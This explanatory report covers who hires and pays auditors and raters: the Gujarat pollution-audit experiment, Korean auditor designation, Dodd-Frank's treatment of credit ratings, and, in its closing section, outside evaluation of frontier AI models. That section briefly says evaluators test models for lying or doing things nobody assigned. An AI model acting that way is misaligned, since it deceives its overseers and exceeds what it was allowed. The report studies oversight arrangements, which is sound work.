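### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of assignment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure emissions three times a year and report to the pollution regulator. The rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to get a new certificate every two years, and allowed the regulator to disqualify firms that filed false reports.

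None of this made the reports reliable. Plants told Duflo and colleagues that they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants in two industrial regions into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, four things changed:

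- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, instead of the plant.
- Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, unannounced, for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

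Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. According to the auditors, 73 percent of the plants were just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, compared with 19 percent according to the colleges.

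Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

Plants with the new auditors also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut water pollution. The share of plants within the limits hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings,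 the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. For instance, higher fees without checks would give a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might later have learned to collude with the colleges.

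Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India created a national system of environmental auditors in August 2025. The rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment, but an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by the plant's owner. The rules leave how fees are paid to later guidelines, so it is not clear whether the national system will keep the central fund.

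Assigned rating agencies would be harder to check than assigned pollution auditors, because a second team can measure a factory's smoke ten days later but nobody can measure a bond's risk that way. A board could pay another agency to rate a random sample of the same bonds, but a disagreement would not show which agency was right. The Gujarat results therefore support taking the choice away from the client, but they give less reason to expect assigned agencies to be accurate.

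### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has assigned auditors for much longer. In 1991 its government began designating auditors for companies that seemed likely to manipulate their accounts (Ryu 2015, *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion*). *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concluded that this may improve audits. But such companies are unusual, and the regulator watches them closely anyway.

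Large frauds continued, mainly in industries such as shipbuilding and construction, even after the country tried making companies rotate audit firms. The government then adopted periodic designation as a last resort, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Under this system, a company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator chooses one for the next three.

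Early research on auditor designation is fairly favourable. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found less earnings smoothing, in which managers move profit between years to make results look steady. A 2025 study, *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments*, compared companies before and after the change with companies that had not yet received a designated auditor. It found that audit quality rose under designation, particularly where auditors put in more work, and fell again when the three-year designation ended.

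The same study found no significant difference, on average, between designated auditors and freely chosen ones who had served their clients for the same length of time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a new auditor, whoever picked it, or from the extra work. Korean companies also argued, in Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, that discretionary accruals may have fallen because designated auditors accepted only the most conventional accounting methods, which would not make the accounts more accurate.

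The cost is easier to see. Average audit fees at listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later, according to a companies' association quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. The accountants' institute put the increase at 82 percent between 2017 and 2020. The law also set standard audit hours and strengthened checks on internal controls, so auditor designation explains only part of the rise.

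The regulator could also assign an auditor on 27 other grounds, such as three years of operating losses, so about half of listed companies came under some form of designation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. These companies still paid the auditor themselves, but they could not threaten to hire another one if the fee was too high. In Gujarat the auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central fund, so an assigned auditor could not overcharge the plant. Under the Senate's plan, issuers would still have paid the agencies, so the board would have had to control fees as well as choose the agency.

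## Removing credit ratings from financial rules

Congress let bond issuers keep choosing and paying their rating agencies, but it tried to make a high rating less valuable to them. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from the rules that rewarded high ones.

### How rules created demand for ratings

| Investor | What depended on the rating before the reforms |
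|---|---|
| Banks | Capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses: 1.6 percent of a securitized bond's value if it was AAA or AA, 16 percent if it was BB |
| Money-market funds | Which debt a fund could buy: generally only the top two short-term grades |
| Life insurers | Capital: 0.4 percent for an AA bond, 10 percent for a B bond |
| Broker-dealers, which trade securities | How much of a bond's value counted toward required capital: more if it was investment grade |

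Suppose a bank's staff think two securitized bonds are equally risky, but one is rated AAA and the other BB. Holding $10 million of the AAA bond requires $160,000 of capital, while holding the same amount of the BB bond requires $1.6 million. The bank will pay more for the AAA bond, so the seller will pay for an AAA rating even if nobody believes it.

Researchers could measure this effect because the SEC recognized a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. DBRS was already rating companies, but its grades now counted under investment rules. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that bond yields then moved toward the level DBRS's grades implied. A DBRS grade one notch higher than the others reduced a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, or $780,000 a year on $200 million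 of bonds.

SEC recognition of DBRS affected yields mainly through its high grades. The rules explain this better than a gain in reputation does, because if recognition had persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, its low grades should have raised yields about as much as its high grades lowered them. Many of the rules use the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. A company rated BBB- and BB+ therefore counts as BB+, just below investment grade. Adding a BBB- from DBRS makes the middle grade BBB-, which is investment grade, while adding a BB changes nothing.

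### What Section 939A ordered

Each federal agency had a year to find every rule that mentioned credit ratings or required an assessment of a security's creditworthiness. It then had to "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*) and substitute a standard it considered appropriate. Investors could still use ratings.

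According to Orrick's *Section 939A*, the Federal Reserve found that most of the references to credit ratings in its rules concerned bank capital. Regulators were slow to find a substitute for ratings in those rules. International regulators had agreed in 2009 on new capital standards that relied on ratings, and HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reported that the ban, 24 lines of an 848-page law, was delaying their adoption in the United States.

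| Rule | Final change | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds national banks may buy | 2012 | The bank's judgement that the issuer can meet its commitments |
| Bank capital for securitized loans | 2013 | A formula |
| Broker-dealer capital | Published in 2014 | The firm's own assessment of credit risk |
| Money-market funds | 2015 | The fund's own assessment of credit risk |
| Trading by banks during a bond sale (Regulation M) | 2023 | A statistical estimate of the chance of default |

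From June 2013, credit unions also had to stop relying on ratings alone. Their regulator played down how much the new rules changed, according to CU Times (2014).

SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) pointed out in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act* that the 2023 change to Regulation M came almost thirteen years after Dodd-Frank. The regulation limits banks' purchases of a new bond while they are selling it, because the purchases could push up its price. The SEC used to exempt investment-grade bonds. It now exempts bonds whose chance of default over the next year, as estimated by a credit risk model, is below 0.055 percent. Lizarraga (2023), another commissioner, said the use of these models was meant to limit evasion and manipulation. Moody's sells such models, so a bank can still rely on Moody's, using its default estimate instead of its rating.

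### The formula for securitized loans

A bank that buys a tranche, or layer, of a pool of loans now uses five inputs to calculate the capital it must hold against that tranche, which eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach* sets out. For example, a bank might hold $10 million of a tranche that absorbs losses between 15 and 25 percent of the pool.

| Input | Meaning | Example |
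|---|---|---|
| K_G | Average capital the bank would need if it held the loans directly | 0.08 |
| W | Share of the loans that are 90 days late, in default or in similar trouble | 0.05 |
| A | Share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche loses anything | 0.15 |
| D | Share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche is worthless | 0.25 |
| p | Fixed by regulators: 0.5, or 1.5 if the pool itself contains securitized bonds | 0.5 |

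The bank first raises K_G to allow for the troubled loans:

K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W = 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.101

Any tranche that lies entirely below K_A needs capital equal to its full value. Above that point, the charge falls as more of the pool stands between the tranche and a loss:

K = (e^(a·u) − e^(a·l)) / (a × (u − l))

Here a = −1 / (p × K_A) = −19.8, u = D − K_A = 0.149 and l = A − K_A = 0.049. K is 0.165, so the bank needs $1.65 million of capital for its $10 million holding. For a tranche that loses money only after losses reach a quarter of the pool, the formula gives less than 0.4 percent, so a minimum charge of 1.6 percent applies, the same as the old charge for an AAA bond.

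The formula has two advantages over the ratings it replaced. The bank must use data no more than 91 days old, so the charge rises soon after borrowers fall behind, whereas the agencies had been much slower to downgrade mortgage securities. If the share of troubled loans doubled to 10 percent, the capital for this tranche would rise to $3.1 million. The formula also uses a higher p for repackaged securities such as CDOs, which raises their charge. With p at 1.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the charge would be $5.3 million.

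However, W counts only borrowers who are already in trouble. A new pool of loans to weak borrowers and a new pool of loans to strong ones can both have a W of zero, and if the loans belong to the same regulatory class, the bank needs the same capital for both. This gives the bank a reason to buy the riskier pool, which pays more interest. A rating agency could at least have examined the borrowers' credit records. Banks could also lower their capital requirements by buying pools just before the loans go bad, though the requirements would rise later.

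### The judgement of money-market funds

Money-market funds hold short-term debt and let customers withdraw cash every day. Under the SEC's old rule, a fund could generally buy only debt that had one of the two highest short-term grades and that the fund itself judged to carry minimal credit risk. In 2015 the SEC dropped the grade requirement but still required funds to judge the credit risk themselves.

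Suppose a fund wants to lend a retailer $50 million for three months. The fund's board usually delegates the credit assessment to the fund's manager, who examines the retailer's finances, the cash and credit lines it could use to repay, its position in its industry and how it would cope with a shock. The manager records the reasons for the decision and keeps checking the retailer until it repays. The manager may still consult ratings, but the fund must report any it considered to the SEC.

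The old ratings limit had offered little protection. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt, which still had high short-term ratings. Investors rushed to withdraw, and the fund closed. But without the ratings limit, a manager who wants to offer a higher yield than competitors has one fewer constraint, and the SEC has to judge afterwards whether the fund's credit assessment was honest. Limits on the length of loans and the amount lent to one borrower still apply, so the absence of a similar failure since 2015 is weak evidence of the change's effect.

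### Commissioned estimates for insurers

The best evidence on replacing ratings comes from insurance, which the states regulate and Section 939A does not cover. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities without a government guarantee. It hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on bonds backed by home loans, and a year later hired BlackRock, another investment firm, to do the same for those backed by commercial mortgages.

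Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how the loss estimates became capital charges. If PIMCO expects a bond to lose 43 percent of its face value, the regulator treats it as worth 57 cents on the dollar. An insurer that values the bond at 60 cents in its own accounts still has 3 cents of expected loss to absorb, or 5 percent of its valuation, which puts the bond in a risk class with a 4.6 percent charge.

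After the crisis, most insurers had already written their mortgage bonds down by about as much as PIMCO and BlackRock expected the bonds to lose. The capital charge on a typical bond therefore fell almost to zero, even though capital is meant to cover losses that are worse than expected. Suppose a bond has an 80 percent chance of losing 5 cents on the dollar and a 20 percent chance of losing 40 cents. The expected loss is 12 cents, so an insurer that values the bond at 88 cents gets the minimum charge of 0.4 percent, or about a third of a cent. If the bond loses 40 cents, the insurer loses another 28 cents.

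The change reduced insurers' required capital by more than $18 billion. Under the old system, the downgrades would have quadrupled the capital charges on mortgage securities between 2008 and 2009. By 2015 the charges were about 92 percent lower than they would have been if based on ratings.

Insurers then kept bonds they would previously have sold. Below-investment-grade bonds averaged 2.6 percent of their mortgage securities from 2005 to 2008. Downgrades pushed the share to 22 percent in 2009, and it reached 34 percent in 2015. Among insurers' other bonds, which still had capital charges based on ratings, the share stayed at about 5 percent. If insurers had simply become more willing to take risks, that share should have risen too.

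Becker and colleagues found further evidence at the points where the new charges jumped. For a life insurer, the charge rose from 1.3 to 4.6 percent once the remaining expected loss passed 2.95 percent of the bond's value. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a bond just above such a cutoff than just below it. They also bought a larger share of new mortgage bonds, especially risky ones, though too few of these were issued to add much risk overall. The published version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), found that financially weaker insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage bonds.

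Regulators may have wanted to stop insurers from selling large amounts at crisis prices, but that does not explain why they gave the same relief to bonds that insurers bought later. Large life insurers gained most, which fits the theory that the industry influenced the rule, but they owned so many mortgage bonds that they would have gained most from any relief. PIMCO and BlackRock invest in such securities themselves, but the researchers found nothing unusual when they compared the two firms' estimates with their holdings and trades.

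The problem was mainly how regulators used the estimates. They could have got much the same result by subtracting write-downs from a charge based on ratings. Removing ratings gave them a chance to rewrite the charges, and they set the new ones too low.

### Where ratings remain

Section 939A does not apply to private contracts. Pension funds often tell their managers to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a manager may have to sell a bond after a downgrade regardless of federal rules. Some company treasurers invest only in money-market funds that have the top rating from a rating agency. When the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds during the pandemic in 2020, it generally required investment-grade ratings, which Section 939A allowed because the terms of an emergency program are not regulations.

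Other countries still use ratings in their rules for banks. When US agencies first proposed to drop ratings, GlobalCapital's *US regulators toss out Basel* noted that they remained central to the European Union's capital law.

American insurance regulators still use ratings for corporate bonds, municipal bonds and most other debt. Insurers have also moved into private loans, for which an agency may issue a rating that only the borrower and its lenders see. US insurers now hold thousands of securities with such ratings. An insurer has to submit an unrated loan to the NAIC's own analysts, who may be stricter. Under the capital charges in Becker and colleagues' study, a life insurer needed $650,000 of capital for a $50 million loan rated BBB- and $2.3 million for one rated BB.

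Private ratings keep the incentive for generous grades but receive much less scrutiny. Private loans rarely trade, so there is usually no market price to check the grade against, and outsiders cannot compare it with another agency's opinion. The NAIC's *Navigating Shifts in Life Insurance* warns that some of insurers' newer investments reduce transparency and describes stricter reporting rules. Capstone, a consultancy, says the NAIC has also revised capital requirements for the riskiest pieces of securitizations and given its valuation office more authority. Since January 2026 the office has been able to challenge a rating that is at least three notches away from its own assessment. This still allows considerable inflation, since a loan the office would rate BB could keep a rating of BBB-, which is two notches higher.

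### The 2026 proposal for banks

On March 19, 2026, the bank regulators proposed new capital rules that keep the formula for securitizations. According to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026), the rules would leave p at 0.5 for ordinary securitizations, whereas a failed 2023 proposal would have doubled it. In the example above, doubling p would have raised the charge from $1.65 million to $3.9 million. The new rules would also cut the minimum charge from 1.6 to 1.2 percent and end a simpler method that some banks can now use instead of the formula.

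The proposal would give the largest banks' own judgement a bigger role in setting capital requirements for corporate loans. Under the current standard method, a bank needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to any company. Under the proposal, it would need $5.2 million if it judged the company investment grade. The banking agencies estimate that about 53 percent of the largest banks' corporate exposures would qualify, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. A bank would therefore benefit from judging its borrowers favourably, a conflict of interest that resembles that of a rating agency paid by the issuer. However, bank examiners can overrule the bank's judgement, and the bank, unlike a rating agency, bears the losses if it overrates a borrower.

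Comments on the US Basel III proposal closed on June 18. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply.

### Less reliance or less visible reliance

Section 939A reduced official reliance on ratings. A bank can no longer cut its required capital by buying a bond with a higher rating, so that part of the demand Kisgen and Strahan measured should have disappeared. It had less effect elsewhere. Money-market funds and credit unions may still use ratings as one input, and private contracts still refer to them.

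The replacements have different weaknesses. Anyone with the data can check a charge under the public securitization formula, but the formula ignores much of what makes a new loan risky. Banks and funds can consider more information in their judgements, but outsiders find these much harder to test. Because the AAA grades on mortgage securities were public, researchers could compare them with later defaults and show how badly they had failed. They cannot do that with a bank's private label of "investment grade". Regulators could collect these labels, compare them with defaults and publish each bank's record, as the SEC already requires rating agencies to publish theirs.

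## Legal liability, supervision and the accuracy of ratings after Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank removed ratings from federal rules, which made a high rating less valuable. It also made inaccurate ratings riskier for the agencies by letting investors sue them more easily and giving the SEC more power to examine and punish them.

### Easier lawsuits and stronger penalties

When investors sued over a bad rating, the agencies used to reply that a rating is an opinion protected by the First Amendment. Investors then had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) reports that this burden of proof kept most suits from reaching trial.

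Under Section 933 of Dodd-Frank, an investor suing a rating agency for fraud can show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation of the bond, or to verify the facts with other sources, instead of showing what its analysts privately believed. For example, if an agency rates a pool of home loans AAA without asking whether anyone confirmed the borrowers' incomes, the skipped check may persuade a judge to let an investor who lost money go ahead with a suit. The agency must then hand over internal documents, which can embarrass it even if it wins.

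Section 933 also removed a legal protection that the agencies had relied on for their forecasts, and it applied the same penalties to them as to audit firms. Section 932 requires the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and lets it suspend an agency's registration for one type of security if the agency's ratings of that type prove inaccurate. An agency could, for example, lose its official status for mortgage securities but keep it for company bonds. The SEC might be more willing to use this penalty than one that shut down a whole firm, since only three large agencies exist.

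Dodd-Frank also exposed the agencies to suits over newly issued bonds. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue without proving fraud if the documents registering a security with the SEC contain a material error. An expert whose work the documents quote, such as an auditor, is liable for errors in that part unless it can show that it investigated reasonably. The SEC's Rule 436(g) had exempted registered rating agencies. Section 939G of Dodd-Frank cancelled the rule, so from July 22, 2010, an issuer needed an agency's consent to quote its rating, and an agency that consented accepted liability.

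### The agencies refuse consent

S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS refused to give consent. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of their documents. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, they could also mention it without consent as "issuer disclosure-related ratings information", for limited purposes such as explaining how a downgrade would affect their borrowing costs.

Sellers of asset-backed bonds, which repay investors from a pool of loans, did not have that option. If a sale depended on the bonds getting a certain rating, SEC rules required the seller to disclose that rating, but the agency would not let the seller quote it.

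Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly withdrew a sale of bonds backed by car loans on July 21, the day President Obama signed Dodd-Frank. The next day, SEC staff told Ford that for six months they would not recommend action against sellers of asset-backed bonds who left out ratings. Ford then went ahead with its $1.08 billion sale, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

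By November the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" (SEC, 2010). An industry group said that without the extension the whole public market for securitized loans would have closed in late January, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(g) Repeal*. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that breaking a rule is still unlawful even if the regulator promises not to enforce it, and urged the SEC to enforce the disclosure requirement in full.

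The relief was still in force in January 2022, when ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC to reverse it, arguing that it contradicted the plain language of Dodd-Frank (Americans for Financial Reform, 2022). Because the agencies avoid Section 11 liability as long as issuers leave out their ratings, the exemption that Congress abolished had continued in practice for more than eleven years.

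Auditors cannot avoid liability in the same way, because a company needs audited accounts to register its securities and an auditor that refused consent would lose the client. The rating agencies risked little by refusing, because investors could read their ratings elsewhere.

### Why penalties might lower ratings

Section 933 and the SEC's new powers did take effect, and Dimitrov and colleagues studied how they affected the ratings of ordinary companies. The threat of punishment might make agencies more careful and their ratings more accurate. It might also lead them to protect themselves by rating companies lower than the evidence warrants, because investors may sue if a bond with an investment-grade rating defaults, whereas hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that repays its debts.

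Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies BBB-. Of these, 100 have run into trouble and each have an 11 percent chance of defaulting within a year. The other 900 are sound and each have a 1 percent chance. The agency can tell the two groups apart but investors cannot, so investors expect 2 percent of the 1,000 companies to default. If a default destroys 60 percent of a bond's value, investors expect to lose 1.2 percent on average.

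If the agency downgrades only the troubled companies, investors can infer from a downgrade that the chance of default is 11 percent. The expected loss rises from 1.2 to 6.6 percent, so the bond's price falls by 5.4 percent. An agency that fears lawsuits might also downgrade 300 sound companies.

| | Only troubled companies downgraded | 300 sound companies downgraded too |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 100 | 400 |
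| Downgraded companies that default | 11 | 14 |
| False warnings | 89 | 386 |
| Defaults among companies still rated BBB- | 9 | 6 |
| Fall in a bond's price on a downgrade | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The cautious agency faces fewer lawsuits because it misses 6 defaults instead of 9. But investors now learn little from a downgrade, and 300 sound companies pay more to borrow.

### Ratings before and after July 2010

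Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 rating announcements, including both changes and confirmations, by the three big agencies on bonds of American nonfinancial companies between January 2006 and May 2012. They compared announcements before and after Dodd-Frank became law, controlling for each company's size, debt, profits and share price volatility.

They expected the largest effect in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three, had little business. Earlier research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P gave better-quality ratings in those industries, apparently because they had more future profit to protect.

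| Change after Dodd-Frank | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price on a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | From 3.89% to 0.91% |

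Prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the law had made ratings harsher and less informative.

The results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB- after the law, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent, because companies were recovering from the recession. Ratings look harsher only when compared with what a statistical model predicts for companies in such good health. The first two rows also measure nearly the same thing. Few bonds default within a year, even among those below investment grade, so almost every poor rating counts as a false warning.

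The agencies also made smaller downgrades after the law, averaging 1.17 notches instead of 1.41. Dividing the average fall in bond prices by these figures gives about 0.73 percent per notch before the law and 0.56 percent after, a smaller decline than in the unadjusted averages. The median fall hardly changed, so the difference in the averages came mainly from fewer very large price falls.

### A different explanation

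deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. He compared ratings of nonfinancial companies from 2004 to June 2007 with those from July 2009 to 2013. His main sample included ratings that had not changed, on the reasoning that an agency that leaves a grade alone is implicitly confirming it.

False warnings fell from 41.5 to 33.7 percent of the bonds that did not default after the crisis, and the fall remained after deHaan controlled for differences between companies and bonds. Before the crisis, 27 percent of defaulting bonds had been rated investment grade a year earlier, and afterwards none had. The drop to none may come from a handful of companies, because deHaan counted each agency's rating of each bond separately and a large borrower has many bonds. The agencies also ranked companies more accurately. Their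 score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and a perfect ranking scores close to 1.

deHaan agreed that investors had come to rely less on ratings. Interest rates on loans followed borrowers' ratings less closely after the crisis, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to a rating. He thought the agencies had lost lenders' trust through their failures on mortgage securities, which had nothing to do with the new law. Fitch, which drew less of the blame for those failures, suffered less. Lenders also began to use ratings more again from about mid-2011, which fits a slow recovery of trust better than a permanent change in the law.

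Evidence from before the law supports him. *The Credit Rating Crisis and the Informational Content of Corporate Credit Ratings* finds that the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a default, responded much less to Moody's announcements during the crisis than before it. The data end in December 2009, seven months before Dodd-Frank passed.

The two studies used different periods, but that alone does not explain why they disagree about accuracy. deHaan found the same or better performance when he moved the end of the crisis to the day Dodd-Frank became law.

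### Stricter standards before 2010

Agencies may have been getting stricter with companies long before Dodd-Frank. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, estimated that a company rated AAA in 1985 would have earned only AA- by 2009 with the same finances. Defaults within each grade declined over the period, so the extra strictness was not fully justified. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found that standards tightened abruptly in 2002, the year of WorldCom's collapse and Sarbanes-Oxley. By 2007, companies with unchanged characteristics were rated 1.5 notches lower.

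A trend like this could account for some of what Dimitrov and colleagues attributed to the law. A drop of three notches in 24 years averages an eighth of a notch a year. The midpoints of the study's two periods are about three years apart, so the old trend alone would have lowered ratings by about 0.4 notches between them.

*The myth of tightening credit rating standards* disputes that standards tightened at all. The apparent trend came mostly from two variables in the models, a company's market value and the volatility of its shares. It largely disappeared when the researchers compared each company with the average company of its time.

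This criticism also applies to Dimitrov and colleagues, whose model of rating levels uses both variables. Share prices had risen and become less volatile by 2011, so the model predicted higher ratings. Agencies try to look past short-term swings and would have been slower to raise their ratings, and this delay could look like harshness. However, the results held when Dimitrov and colleagues added controls for the economy and the stock market.

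The study's best evidence for a real change in ratings is that the change was concentrated in industries where Fitch was weak. The study found no such pattern after the 2001 recession, although ratings were harsher then too. But the pattern suggests agencies were protecting their reputations, which the crisis had damaged, so they had reason to do this even without the law. Dodd-Frank applied to all the large agencies at once, so researchers have no similar, unaffected agencies to compare them with. The law probably made the agencies somewhat more cautious about companies, but the evidence that it made ratings less accurate is weak. Neither study covers mortgage securities, whose ratings were the reason Congress acted.

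Other studies compare companies instead of agencies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the law than similar companies without ratings. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Acquisition Activity* (2025) found that companies became more selective about takeovers, and that share prices reacted better to the deals they made. Fear of a downgrade can therefore discourage both good and bad investments.

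Companies on the border of investment grade also became less likely to buy a third rating after Dodd-Frank, according to *The Game Changer* (2021). This is probably due more to the removal of ratings from federal rules than to the threat of lawsuits.

### Examinations by the SEC

SEC staff publish a report on their examinations of rating agencies every year, most recently in April 2026. The first, in 2011, covered ten agencies and found that some had failed to follow their own rating methods, according to Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*. Carrier Management (2013) reported that two years later one large agency and five smaller ones still had this problem, and that four of the smaller ones had not separated their analysts from their business staff. The 2018 examinations found that procedures had improved but that some agencies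 did not follow their own criteria, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018). The February 2024 report included a more routine finding, that a small agency had not stored confidential documents securely, according to Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024).

These findings concern procedures, and an agency can correctly follow a bad method. The reports also describe agencies by size instead of naming them, so investors cannot use the reports to choose between agencies. The PCAOB, by contrast, publishes a separate report on each audit firm.

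The SEC has occasionally gone further. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and to stop rating one kind of commercial mortgage security for a year. The SEC had accused S&P of using looser assumptions for these ratings than it had disclosed to investors. In 2024 six agencies paid more than $49 million in total because they had not kept staff messages about ratings.

### The settlements and favours to clients

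The largest penalties were for ratings issued before the crisis, so the easier standard for lawsuits did not affect them. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, and S&P settled with the department and a group of states in February 2015 for about $1.4 billion. Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017 for about $864 million. Together, the two settlements equal less than five months of the big three agencies' 2007 revenue. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, separately obtained $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's.

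Both agencies renewed their commitment to impartial ratings in their government settlements. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether the agencies had changed, using $900 billion of loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind. A downgrade from A to A- would have raised the interest rate by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year, while a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing. If agencies graded only on risk, they would ignore this difference.

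The agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, a typical amount of variation. The bias was stronger for clients that were potentially more profitable. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, so the result cannot simply reflect stronger companies choosing these contracts. The bias also held for companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies.

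The bias was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and the researchers found no sign that it weakened after the settlements. So an agency can grade companies more strictly on average, as Dimitrov and colleagues believed, and still spare the clients that a downgrade would hurt most. The banks that made the loans seemed to know about the bias, because they charged higher interest where a downgrade would cost the borrower more. They were also quicker to sell those loans, often to mutual funds and other investors that demanded less extra interest for the same risk.

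## Who hires, pays and checks AI evaluators

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now invite outsiders to check their work. Until 2026 no American state required an outside audit of these companies. Between July and September of that year, Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors, and six large companies promised outside checks in an accord they signed at the White House.

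### Outside evaluation in late 2026

An evaluator usually gives a model questions or tasks and studies how it responds. Some tests measure abilities such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Evaluators may also review the company's safety procedures. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), after a poor result a company may restrict the model, disclose the problem or postpone the release.

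AI companies control most of the evaluation process. They invite the evaluator, decide what it may see and for how long, and often supply money or computing power. Many evaluators are small nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Nobody has settled who should fund them, how much access they should have or who they should report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

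Governments also test models under agreements with the companies that develop them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's British counterpart had tested an Anthropic model before its launch. Government testers do not depend on fees from the company, but the company can stop cooperating if it dislikes their findings.

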